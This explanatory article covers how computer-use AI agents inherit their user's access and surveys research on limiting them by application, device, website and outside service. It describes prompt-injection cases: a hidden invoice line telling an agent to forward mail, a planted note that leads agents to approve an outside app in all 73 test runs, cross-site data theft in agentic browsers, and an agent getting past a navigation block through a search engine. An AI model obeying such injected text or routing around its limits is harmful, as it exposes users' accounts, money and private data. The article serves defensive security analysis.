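# What a Computer Use Agent May Access: Limits on Applications, Devices and Outside Services

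## How computer use agents work and what limits their reach

A computer use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that can do this, and developers use them to fill in forms, test websites and run older applications that lack an interface for other software. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can change files, send messages and spend money. What it can do depends on its scope of control, meaning the applications, data, device functions and services it can read or act on. By default, an agent has close to the same access as its user.

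That access is much wider than most jobs need. Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to pay an invoice that a flour supplier emailed this morning. The agent has to open one message, read the attached PDF, go to the bank's website, enter a payee, an amount and a reference, and submit one payment. The same laptop also holds years of correspondence, the staff's payroll records and a browser logged in to a dozen other sites.

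### The loop

The AI model never touches the computer directly. Between them sits an agent program, ordinary software that passes the model pictures of the screen and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model asks for. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers, sets out the cycle. For the invoice it would run roughly like this:

1. The agent program sends the model the owner's request, along with the kinds of action on offer.
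2. The model replies with an action, most likely a request for a screenshot.
3. The agent program captures the screen and returns the image.
4. The model finds the mail program in the image and replies with a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates.
5. The agent program turns the coordinates into real mouse input and reports back. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, with fresh screenshots, until the model answers in text alone or the program reaches its limit on the number of turns.

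OpenAI describes the same loop for its own models, and so does Google's *Computer use*, where the opening request already carries a screenshot.

Some agents read the accessibility interface instead of, or as well as, screenshots. This interface is a set of operating system functions, built for screen readers and other assistive technology, that lets one program read and operate the controls of another. According to AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, an overview for developers, the two views expose different things. A screenshot includes text inside images, while the accessibility view gives a control's role and exact value and may differ from what appears on the screen. So an agent program that blacks out part of a screenshot may leave the same data readable through the accessibility interface.

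The model can also request several actions at once. Anthropic's Claude often does so, and because a single turn can complete a whole sequence, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm serious actions to run that check before each action. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing short scripts with loops and conditions. These scripts are harder to inspect with an agent program built to check single clicks.

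### Why the agent inherits the user's reach

Anthropic's toolset has 17 actions, including `left_click`, `scroll`, `type` and `key`. None of them specifies a file, an application or an account. The effect of a left click depends on what is under the pointer, so the same action can open an email, approve a payment or empty the bin.

An agent that works through programming interfaces can do only what someone has built a tool for. If a developer gives a model one function that fetches an invoice and another that schedules a payment, the model cannot read the payroll records, because no function does that. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as a weakness. But the limit is good for security, and an agent that controls a computer through the screen does not have it.

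Security researchers call the result ambient authority, meaning access that comes with the session instead of being granted for the task. *TClone* (2026), which presents a system for copying live desktops for agents to work in, lists browser cookies, keys for remote servers, access tokens, personal files and internal company services as commonly within reach on a desktop. It also found that in real tasks such as browsing and coding, both humans and agents touched orders of magnitude fewer files than the file system held. That suggests much tighter limits would be workable, although measuring file use after one task does not show which files the next will need.

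Ambient authority is most dangerous when the agent takes instructions from more than one party. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites a 1988 paper by Hardy on the "confused deputy", a privileged program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". The bakery's agent gets its authority from the owner, but whoever wrote the email supplies some of the text that steers it.

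The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this principle is hard to apply to agents. An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and anyone can check the list against the code. An agent's job depends on what the user asks for. The paper's example is a browser agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody knows those limits until the user types the request, and they change if the user then asks for a summary of the issue.

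*Visual Authority Drift* (2026) defines least privilege more strictly, as the minimum permission that suffices for a task. This excludes both broader access and a refusal of access the task needs. Refusal grants the least access, but it leaves the agent unable to do the work. When a task needs several permissions, each must be the minimum, so an agent with read-only access to a single email but unrestricted access to the bank does not meet the definition.

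### Three boundaries

The most useful guide to where to draw such limits comes from user experience research. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, presents a taxonomy of the design questions that these agents raise. The team first studied eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, watching the demonstration videos and using each available agent for 30 minutes. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the same study, lists nine, apparently because it counts the two versions of UI-TARS and of AutoGLM as one agent each. The team then showed a draft of the taxonomy to eight designers, engineers and researchers at a large technology company and revised it.

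Finally, 20 users took part in a test in which a researcher in another room secretly played the agent. Participants typed requests and watched the "agent" book a holiday rental or shop online. The six tasks included planted mistakes and risky steps such as a purchase. The sessions added no subcategories to the taxonomy, which ended up with 21.

One subcategory is the agent's scope, which Liang and colleagues define by whether the agent's access and control stay within the current application, extend across the device, or reach external tools and services. In the invoice example, these three boundaries separate the access the agent needs from access it has but doesn't need.

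| Boundary | Needed to pay the invoice | Merely reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one application | One message and its attachment | Every other message, password resets included; the buttons that send, forward and delete |
| Across the device | The mail program and the browser | Payroll files, photographs, other open windows, the microphone |
| In outside services | One payment from one bank account | Other accounts, saved payees and transfer limits; every other site with an open session |

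One participant never wanted an agent to open a health app, and another wanted explicit approval before an agent left the browser or switched on the microphone. These remarks are weaker evidence than the rest of the study. The make-believe agent never left a web page, so participants were describing what they imagined wanting, and all 20 worked at a large technology company and already knew of such agents. Under the taxonomy, designers should show users the scope and let them control it, but no particular design is recommended. Cheng and colleagues call their categories "explicitly non-opinionated" because they consider the field too young for firm guidelines.

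### Reading, acting and sending data out

Within each boundary, an agent may read data, act on something, or send data to somebody else. The bakery's agent needs to read one email, create one payment and send the bank a few payment details. It doesn't need to send email. An owner might let it read the whole mailbox on condition that nothing leaves the machine.

That condition is hard to keep, because reading data often involves sending it somewhere. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, each screenshot goes to the company that runs the model, and OpenAI tells developers that turning off response storage does not end all data retention. OpenAI's safety advice also treats typing sensitive information into a form as transmission, even if nobody submits the form. Opening a web page can send data out too. AI Engineer recounts a case in which text on a page could steer a browser assistant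 to an outside web address that contained private information. An agent allowed only to read mail and browse the web can therefore still leak private information.

The usual cause is prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and mistakes for instructions. The supplier's PDF might contain a line in white type telling the agent to forward the last fifty emails to a stranger. Ignoring all instructions in documents would not work as a defence, because the agent is supposed to take the account number and the amount from the invoice. Christodorescu and colleagues write that useful and harmful cases share a mechanism but differ in where an instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

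Models have become much harder to fool. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use with its newest safeguards on, when the attacker was allowed 100 attempts per environment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 records no successful attack on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the previous Opus model. However, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and attackers also use methods outside the test set. Anthropic's developer documentation, which now uses Opus 5.5 in its examples, still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content.

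### Four places to enforce a limit

The easiest way to limit an agent is to instruct the model. The owner can write "pay this invoice and touch nothing else", and no other mechanism makes it so easy to set such an exact rule. But instructions don't guarantee that the model will comply. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model trained never to do something will still do it with some probability, and that an attacker can search for the one case in a hundred where it does. Anthropic likewise explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions shape only what the model tries to do.

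The agent program can also limit what the agent does, since every requested action passes through it and it can refuse any of them. OpenAI publishes a worked example in which a model has to reveal the pickup details for a parcel. The program permits only screenshots and a left click inside the rectangle of one control. It checks the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved, and it blocks all network requests from the page. With these restrictions, the model could do almost nothing even if an attacker completely fooled it.

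But the developer in that example knew the page in advance. On an arbitrary website, a rule about clicks gives little protection, because the program has a click's coordinates but no information about what the click will do. An agent may also be able to get the same result another way. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats the screen, the command line, programming interfaces and scripts as separate routes to the same effect, so blocking the "delete" button leaves the delete command available. The program's checks can also contain mistakes. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a file path that sits inside a permitted folder but links to a payroll folder elsewhere, and a check on the name alone lets it through. The most serious problem is an agent that can edit the file containing its own rules.

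Requests for the user's approval belong here too, because a program has to hold the action back until the user answers. The approval step is only as reliable as that program.

The operating system can stop an agent even when both the model and the agent program have failed. It can block access to a folder, the microphone or, on a Mac, screen recording. But it protects only what somebody has configured it to protect. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox, which the operating system enforces on the agent's commands, restricts everything the agent reads. The system's usual permissions are also too coarse to distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief once the agent may control the browser.

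Gong and colleagues try to identify what each on-screen control does. Their system, CSAgent, traces the control to the code that runs when someone presses it, and an operating system service checks a rule for that function before it runs. Across three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36 percent of attacks, added 6.83 percent to response time and cut the agents' usefulness by 9.33 percent. Someone has to prepare the rules for every application beforehand, and the design assumes that neither the agent program nor the apps are malicious.

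An outside service sets the final limits on access to its own data. If a bank caps daily transfers or requires a code from the owner's phone to add a payee, those rules apply however the agent connects and whatever happens on the laptop. A connector, which links the agent to a service without using the screen, can use a token that lets the agent read mail but not send it. When the agent works in the owner's signed-in session instead, the bank generally can't tell it from the owner, and can't see what it does in the mail program. A warning on the bank's page gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent that can click "Pay" can also confirm the payment. AI Engineer gives the example of Zendesk, a help-desk service with a draft mode that makes the user confirm a reply before it is sent. Whoever controls the screen can turn that mode off.

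## Limits inside a single application

Permission systems usually allow or block an entire application, such as the mail program. That is too coarse for the bakery's invoice, which requires only one message and one payment. A tighter rule has to specify something inside the application, such as a record (this message), a field (the amount, but not the card's security code), a window (the payment form, but not the settings) or an action (create, but not delete).

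Such rules are easy to write but hard to apply to an agent that works through the screen, because the program enforcing them receives only the location where the agent is about to click.

### What a click will do

Rules based on screen coordinates don't work because, as *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out, what lies at a point such as (246, 1023) varies with the site, the screen resolution and the state of the page. Key presses are no easier to restrict, because a key such as Delete has no coordinates and its effect depends on what is selected.

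Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the terms in which people state a rule ("don't delete mail") and the terms in which a program has to enforce it ("a click occurred here"). Conventional software has layers that narrow the gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an operating system that controls which files a browser may write, while the browser controls which cookies go to which site. An agent turns a sentence directly into clicks, with no layer where a rule about deleting mail could be enforced.

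Forbidding individual actions doesn't help much either. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

A click's meaning has to come from something other than the click itself, so researchers have tried getting it from the application's developer, the source code, the requests a page sends to its server and the page's markup.

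### AC4A: permissions on records

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) requires a four-part declaration for each application: at least one tree of resources, a list of actions, a function that works out which permissions an access requires, and a function that compares permissions. Each permission pairs a place in the tree with an action.

The calendar's tree runs from year to month to day. Each node stands for a set of calendar entries, and a parent's set includes its children's entries. `Year(2026)::Month(October)` means every entry in October 2026. A question mark is a wildcard, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means every entry from any January. Trees can also include individual fields. The credit card tree has separate branches for the security code, the expiry date and the transactions, and a user can narrow the transactions to a single month or to the five most recent.

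Each application defines its own actions. Most would use read, write and create, with write covering both changes and deletion. Keeping create separate lets an agent add a calendar event without being able to change or delete existing ones.

AC4A checks an access by taking the resources the agent needs and subtracting the agent's permissions one at a time. The comparison function, `resource_difference(Need, Have)`, does each subtraction and returns the part of the need that the permission doesn't cover. AC4A allows the access if nothing is left at the end and refuses it otherwise. It runs this check separately for each action.

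| The agent holds | It asks to | Left uncovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, `Year(2026)` | read October 2026 | nothing | allowed |
| read, October 2026 | read `Year(2026)` | the other eleven months | refused |
| read, `Year(2026)` | create an event on 15 October 2026 | the whole request | refused |

Read access to the year covers October because October's entries are a subset of the year's. Access to October alone doesn't cover the year, because subtracting October from the year leaves eleven months. Separate access to all twelve months is enough only if the comparison function can combine them into the full year. A cruder function might return the whole year after each subtraction, and the agent would be wrongly refused.

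Overlapping permissions are also harder to take away. If the user has already granted read access to 2026, AC4A flags a new permission for October as redundant. But if the user granted October first and the year later, both stay in force, and deleting either one leaves October readable because the other still covers it. Sharma and Grossman leave users to keep track of this, which seems a lot to ask of someone who clicks "remove" and reasonably expects the access to end.

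The check is safe only if the comparison function is correct. The paper states that the check stays safe as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and give the agent access to everything. The function must never leave out a resource that the agent still lacks.

### From calls and pages to permissions

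AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use APIs and agents that use web pages, but it uses a different method for each to determine which permissions an access requires.

For a programming interface, the developer's function uses the name of the call and its arguments to determine what access the call requires. A request for events from 1 to 31 January 2024 requires read access to that month. For a request covering 1 January to 15 February 2026, the developer could require access to 46 separate days or round up to two whole months. AC4A cannot check the function's result. If the function lists only January for the second request, the agent also gets the events from 1 to 15 February, which nobody authorised.

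The paper's own sample classifies a call's action by looking for words in its name, such as "reserve" or "update", and defaults to "read" when it finds none of them. "Delete" is not one of those words, so the sample would wrongly classify a call named `delete_event` as a read.

Web pages have no such calls, so AC4A uses a configuration file for each page. The file contains selectors, which are patterns that pick out elements in the page's markup, and links each to a resource and an action. In the file for Outlook's calendar, the grid of events requires read access, the "New event" button requires create access and the "Save" button requires write access. AC4A can also take values from the page as it runs, such as the month from the page's header and the date of a new event from the start date field. AC4A covers any element the agent lacks permission for with a dark box marked with an X, and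 checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

Sharma and Grossman tried this on a flight booking that involved Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With read access to June 2026 in the Outlook calendar, the agent could see June but not July, and it couldn't add an event on 29 June. With read access to flights on Expedia, it could see the search results but not a car rental pop-up. It could book flight DL 1847 only after the user granted create access for that flight, and it still couldn't read the credit card. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real sites, but the paper doesn't report attack success rates, delays or the number of failed tasks, so it gives little idea of how well AC4A would work in daily use.

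The permission model also can't express some useful rules. For example, a user can't yet allow only checkouts below $200. Since permissions last until someone removes them, write access granted to change one event also lets the agent delete another on the same day.

### CSAgent: rules on functions

CSAgent, the system by Gong and colleagues that traces on-screen controls to code, applies its rules to functions instead of records. A rule for deleting files, for example, allows a deletion only under specified conditions.

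App developers or system administrators write these rules during development, before any user makes a request, using a language model to draft them. For a command or a programming interface, the model works from the documentation. Screen-based apps rarely have such documentation, so the model searches the source code for event handlers, the pieces of code that run when someone presses a control, and another tool then traces everything those handlers call. The resulting file ships with the app and classes each function as normal, conditional or dangerous. Normal functions are always allowed, conditional ones are subject to rules, and dangerous ones need special handling such as the user's confirmation.

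Gong and colleagues prepare the rules in advance partly because models write them inconsistently. When they had a model write rules for the same function several times, with its randomness set to zero, the versions had an average similarity of only 0.76. Rules prepared in advance may also contain mistakes, but developers can correct them once for everybody.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what a user will want. CSAgent therefore predicts the likely purposes of each function and attaches different rules to each. For deleting a file, the paper gives three:

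- To clear out temporary files, the file must be old and in a temporary folder.
- To remove a particular file, the user must have named it, and the system must not depend on it.
- To tidy up many files, they must be confirmed duplicates or outdated, and a recent backup must exist.

At run time, a second model reads the user's request, picks the matching purposes and extracts details such as a recipient's name. It runs while the agent is still working out its first step, so the user waits less. When the agent then requests a click, CSAgent finds the control at the click's coordinates in the screen's control tree and uses its identifiers to look up the function. It refreshes values that change quickly and tests every rule for that function and purpose. If a rule fails, CSAgent either asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what was wrong.

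### What the tests measured

The team tested CSAgent on three benchmarks and compared it with a system that had a model write rules before each action.

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Attacks that succeeded with rules written at run time | Delay added by CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Programming interfaces | 1.97% | 4.82% | 48.46% |
| AgentBench | Command line | 0.11% | 1.00% | under 5% |
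| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | 1.21% | 5.09% | under 5% |

The headline result that CSAgent stopped 99.36 percent of attacks comes from a geometric mean of the three success rates. A plain average gives 98.9 percent, which is only slightly lower. The headline delay of 6.83 percent is more misleading, because a plain average of the three delays would be above 16 percent, and an agent working through programming interfaces took almost 50 percent longer.

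The benchmarks also use different kinds of tests. AgentDojo contains real prompt injections, and 47.18 percent of them succeeded when the agent had no protection. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and Seed1.6, which are well behind current models, so that baseline is probably too high for today's agents. For the other two benchmarks, the team paired user requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many CSAgent let through. This is a fair test of whether the rules catch a wrong action, but it doesn't show whether an attacker who studied the rules could find a harmful action that they allow.

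CSAgent reduced usefulness by 9.33 percent on average, but the loss was much larger on AgentDojo during attacks, where agents completed 35.48 percent of the users' tasks with CSAgent and 53.75 percent without it. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat service, completion fell from 64.76 to 18.10 percent. Gong and colleagues explain that they had classed email and web content as untrusted, so CSAgent blocked actions that depended on it. They also ended a task at the first failed check, whereas in ordinary use the user could approve the action and let the agent continue.

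The bakery's invoice would raise this problem. The account number comes from a PDF that arrived by email, not from the owner's request, so a rule that accepts only trusted values can't confirm it. CSAgent would have to ask the owner, who would need to compare the number with an earlier invoice.

### Buttons whose effect changes

A page can change after the agent has looked at it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on pages that change in this way. In one case, the user wants a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks, while the button's appearance and position stay the same.

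All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that addressed a control by its identity instead of its coordinates often still clicked the right button when the layout shifted, but this didn't help when the price changed and the button didn't move.

CSAgent has the same strength and much the same weakness. It looks up the control just before the click, so it can handle a button that has moved. But if an app uses the same button for "Next" and, on the last page, for "Pay", both have the same identifier, and the rule must either treat every "Next" as a payment or find another value that tells them apart. CSAgent can take values from the user's request, the system, the function's parameters and the agent's earlier actions. Gong and colleagues don't list text on the screen as a source, so CSAgent's rules may not be able to use a price that appears only there.

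AC4A handles some changes better because it can read the page. If the agent moves a new event from 29 June to 2 July, the "Save" button then requires permission for July. But AC4A can't compare a price with a limit.

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the requests sent to a website's server, so it does not depend on how buttons are labelled. On most websites, an action that matters ends in such a request. ceLLMate relies on an "agent sitemap", a list of what each kind of request does. In their Amazon example, one entry identifies the request that places an order, and a rule allows it only if the total is no more than $50.

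The request doesn't include the order total, so ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page beforehand and slow the agent down to avoid using an old figure. A limit of $50 per order still permits two orders of $49, so the system also needs a counter. ceLLMate doesn't yet cover sites that send changes over a continuous connection, as many do for live updates.

To test the enforcement, the team wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, and ceLLMate blocked them all. Every script attempted something the rules prohibited, so the test did not cover an attacker who stays within the rules, for instance by posting private data in a comment that the agent is allowed to write.

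Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard that works alongside any of these systems. It records changes to the page while the model is generating its next action and cancels the click if anything relevant has changed. This cuts the time in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to around a tenth of a second. On a page full of rotating advertisements, it could also cancel many harmless clicks.

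### Permitted and forbidden records on one screen

Limiting what an agent sees is harder than limiting what it does. A screenshot of an inbox can capture both the flour supplier's message and the password reset email next to it. CSAgent can stop the agent from pressing a button, but it has no rule for which subject lines appear in the screenshot.

AC4A can hide parts of a page, but only as finely as its configuration file divides the page. The Outlook file treats the whole calendar grid as one element that requires read access to every day of the month, so an agent with permission for 15 June alone would see none of it. The file can also show an agent too much. The week of Monday 29 June 2026 runs into July, but the file takes only one month's name from the page's header. If that name is June, permission for June also reveals the first days of July. Through the programming interface, the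 same agent could request just the days it was allowed to see.

Masking each item separately gives finer control. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on a phone before a screenshot is sent to a remote model. If the user wants to send Bob a beach photo, the system tries to leave Bob's name and the right photo visible while masking the other contacts and pictures. It first infers from the request what the agent needs, then identifies the type of screen and checks each piece of text or image for relevance.

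The team planted private details in 28 tasks and scored how much of this material the screenshots revealed in successful runs. The score fell from 0.766 with no protection to 0.268 with the system, so roughly a quarter of the planted material still got through. Anonymising text alone lowered the score only to 0.752, because photos and layout also reveal a lot. The system made the agent less reliable, and it completed 64 of 116 AndroidWorld tasks, down from 77. The system also treats unrecognised screens as public.

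The masks themselves probably cause some of the lost tasks. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a set of annotated screenshots for testing privacy protection, black boxes over private content made models worse at finding the right place to click. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 96.54 to 70.59 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97.92 to 77.51 percent. Newer models may cope better, but masks remove some information the agent needs, such as a name, and even a better model can't recover it from the image.

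Masking isn't good enough yet for an owner who needs to be certain which records an agent reads. It's safer for the application to leave out all other records before it draws the screen.

### Applications that declare nothing

Most applications come with no resource tree, rule file or agent sitemap. What happens then varies a great deal between systems.

With AC4A, outsiders can fill the gap for a web page. Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without help from Microsoft. The file identifies the calendar grid by the class name `ZlutZ`, which looks machine-generated and could change with any update. AC4A leaves elements visible when no selector matches them, so if Microsoft renamed that class, the agent would gain access to the whole calendar and nobody would see an error. For programming interfaces, Sharma and Grossman suggest the safer choice of requiring broad permissions for any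 unknown call. ceLLMate also adds no protection where its sitemap has a gap.

CSAgent is stricter. When it can't find a function, it asks the user or tells the agent to find another way. But its drafting tool needs source code for screen-based apps, and few companies publish theirs.

An agent can learn something from a web page without any declaration, because browsers already have rules about what each element can do. A link can open another page and a form can submit its fields, but a plain heading can do neither. INTACT, the system in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), uses these rules to refuse a click on a heading, whatever its text. It also shows the model one element at a time when deciding on actions, so an instruction hidden in an advertisement can't lead directly to a click on the site's own "Buy" button. It asks the user before acting on anything that came from a third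 party.

In a test on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8 percent of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1 percent for a conventional planner. Those that got past INTACT's could only trigger a question to the user. Showing the model so little at a time disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks. This is a strong result for a method that needs nothing from the site. However, the markup shows only that a button sends a request, not that the request spends money. The agent also can't use controls that a site has built entirely with its own scripts unless the developer has labelled their role.

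Somebody therefore has to declare which actions are important, and the developer is the obvious candidate. Meng and colleagues compare this work to writing documentation for a programming interface, and argue that developers have good reason to protect their users. They built a list of 51 GitLab operations by hand. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask for less in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*. They propose a short file in which a site can forbid clicks on certain elements, require human confirmation or limit an agent to ten posts an hour. Compliance is voluntary, so these limits apply only if the agent program enforces them. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should call named operations with defined inputs. A rule could then apply directly to "pay invoice", without anyone needing to interpret a click.

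The work grows with the number of ways to do the same thing. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* tests its method on a model deployment with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes to list. Approval for one route doesn't carry over to another, so an agent with permission to share a file by clicking needs a new approval to share it from the command line. The method can't find a route that someone forgot to list.

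A bank might well do all this, since it already has to control payments. The maker of a small business program from 2009 probably won't, and may no longer exist, but old programs like that are among the main reasons to use a screen-based agent. An employer's IT department or a group of volunteers would have to write the declarations for these programs, much as volunteers maintain filter lists for ad blockers, and someone would have to check the declarations after every update.

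## Websites and signed-in accounts in the browser

A permission system that works app by app treats the browser as a single app, but the bakery owner uses it to reach mail, bank, payroll and tax accounts. Each site recognises the owner by a session cookie, a token that the browser attaches to every request so that the owner doesn't have to type the password again. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that an agent working in that browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its requests as part of a valid session.

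Agent makers advertise this access. OpenAI shut down its own browser, Atlas, on 9 August 2026, and in October it added Atlas's computer use features to its ChatGPT extension for Chrome. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026), the extension can send messages, fill in forms, download files and work on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce. The Chrome Web Store lists about 7 million users for the extension.

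### How an agent gets around the browser's own separation

Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme, host name and port. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give a set of example comparisons. For a bank page at `https://www.bank.example/accounts`, they would come out like this:

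| Other page | Same origin? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| `https://www.bank.example/payments` | Yes | Only the path |
| `http://www.bank.example/accounts` | No | The scheme |
| `https://bank.example/accounts` | No | The host name |
| `https://www.bank.example:8080/accounts` | No | The port |

The browser blocks a script on one page from reading another page's data unless the two pages have the same scheme, host and port. A shopping site in one tab therefore can't read the bank balance in the next. This rule, called the same-origin policy, still lets the user copy an account number from an email into the bank's payment form, because a person doing that knows where the number is going.

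An agent moves data between websites the way a person does, but nobody has necessarily decided where the data should go. If it reads an account balance on a bank's page, the balance is still in the agent's record of the session when the agent types into another site a few steps later. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read data across origins.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can leak data between sites without an attacker. A user might ask the agent to summarise a page that embeds another site's page in a frame, and to write the summary in a text box on the outer page. If the agent summarises everything it sees, the outer site receives the embedded site's data. An attacker can cause a similar leak deliberately by placing instructions on one site for the agent to write out what it saw on another.

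In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They carried out a full data theft on Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, so a successful prompt injection could have led to theft there too. They conclude that in all of these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

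The attack works only if the sensitive page allows other sites to embed it, which a bank can refuse. But an advertisement in a frame can also use the attack to steal information from the page around it. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox were less exposed, mainly because they could see and do less.

Hossen tested what happens when an agent reads on one site and acts on another. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about billing exports. A two-sentence note on that page claims that the work is blocked until someone clears an "access review" and tells the reader to choose the default positive option. The agent follows a link to a different origin, presses "Approve access" for an outside company's app and reports this as progress. In a second scenario, the agent registers an address where the service will send all future billing events.

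Without a defence, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 carried out the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the attack, the agents did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs. Telling Haiku that only the user's task could authorise an approval still left 7 of 10 consent attacks working. The 73 out of 73 result is probably far above the rate in shipping products, because the sites were mock-ups and the agents ran in an open-source framework without a commercial product's safety checks.

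### Chrome's limit on origins

Google gives Chrome's agent its own version of the same-origin policy. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it may also click and type. It may not access any other origins, and Chrome hides their frames from the model. The agent may send what it has read only to read-writable origins.

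The model that plans the task proposes the origins, and a separate gating function checks whether they are relevant. That function doesn't receive the text of web pages, so a malicious invoice can't influence it directly, though the invoice might still lead the planner to propose a bad site. If the task needs a new site partway through, or a page redirects on its own, a second model checks the new site before Chrome opens it.

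The user usually has no part in that decision. Chrome asks the user before opening sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before making a payment or sending a message, or hands the last step to the user.

Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model, since opening one can send private data out. It allows them only if they are known and public.

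To handle the bakery's invoice, the agent needs write access to the bank's site. It also needs write access to the mail site if it is to open the supplier's email itself, because opening a message in webmail takes a click and the agent can click only on writable origins. That access also lets it press "Send". The owner could avoid this by opening the message and sharing that tab with the agent, since Chrome lets the planner use pages the user has shared. No similar workaround helps at the bank, where the payment form and the transfer limits probably share an origin. Giving the agent access to the form but not the limits takes a system such as AC4A, which sets permissions for parts of a page.

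It is also unclear how much of this design Chrome enforces. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for their attack in Chrome about two months later. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but doesn't mention a separate set for reading.

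### Approval site by site

Anthropic and OpenAI give the user more of a say, although less by default than the phrase "site-by-site approval" suggests.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of the extension's side panel. In the older version, with manual approval on, Claude writes a plan listing the sites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and must ask before using any other site. The newer version runs as a session of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, and doesn't use such a plan. With manual approval on, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action, allow all actions on the website, or refuse.

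However, the newer panel starts in a different mode, "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions, blocks any that look unsafe and asks the user only when it judges that necessary. On most sites, Claude therefore decides whether to start work. If it keeps blocking actions, it goes back to asking at every step. A third mode removes both the questions and the screening.

Even when a user has chosen "always allow" for a site, Claude is supposed to ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The authorisation rule should apply to Hossen's attack, provided Claude recognises that the button grants one. Hossen's note never used the word "authorisation", and the same warning to the model worked far better on pages with more explicit labels, where the attack succeeded in only one of 10 runs.

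The guide also prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode. Claude could read the bakery's invoice and, with permission, open the bank's site, but the owner would have to make the payment.

OpenAI offers three browsers for an agent to work in. All of them ask before using a new site unless the user has changed the settings. The main difference is in which signed-in accounts the agent gets:

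| Browser | Where it runs | Accounts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Every account signed in there |
| Built-in browser | The ChatGPT desktop app | Accounts signed in inside that browser |
| Cloud browser | A remote computer | Accounts the user has signed in to for ChatGPT's use |

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes the extension before the October upgrade. For each new site, the user can allow access for the current chat, always allow it or decline. Permission covers everything on a host, such as example.com. A setting that turns off these permission questions is labeled "Elevated Risk". The user must approve access to browsing history separately each time and cannot allow it permanently.

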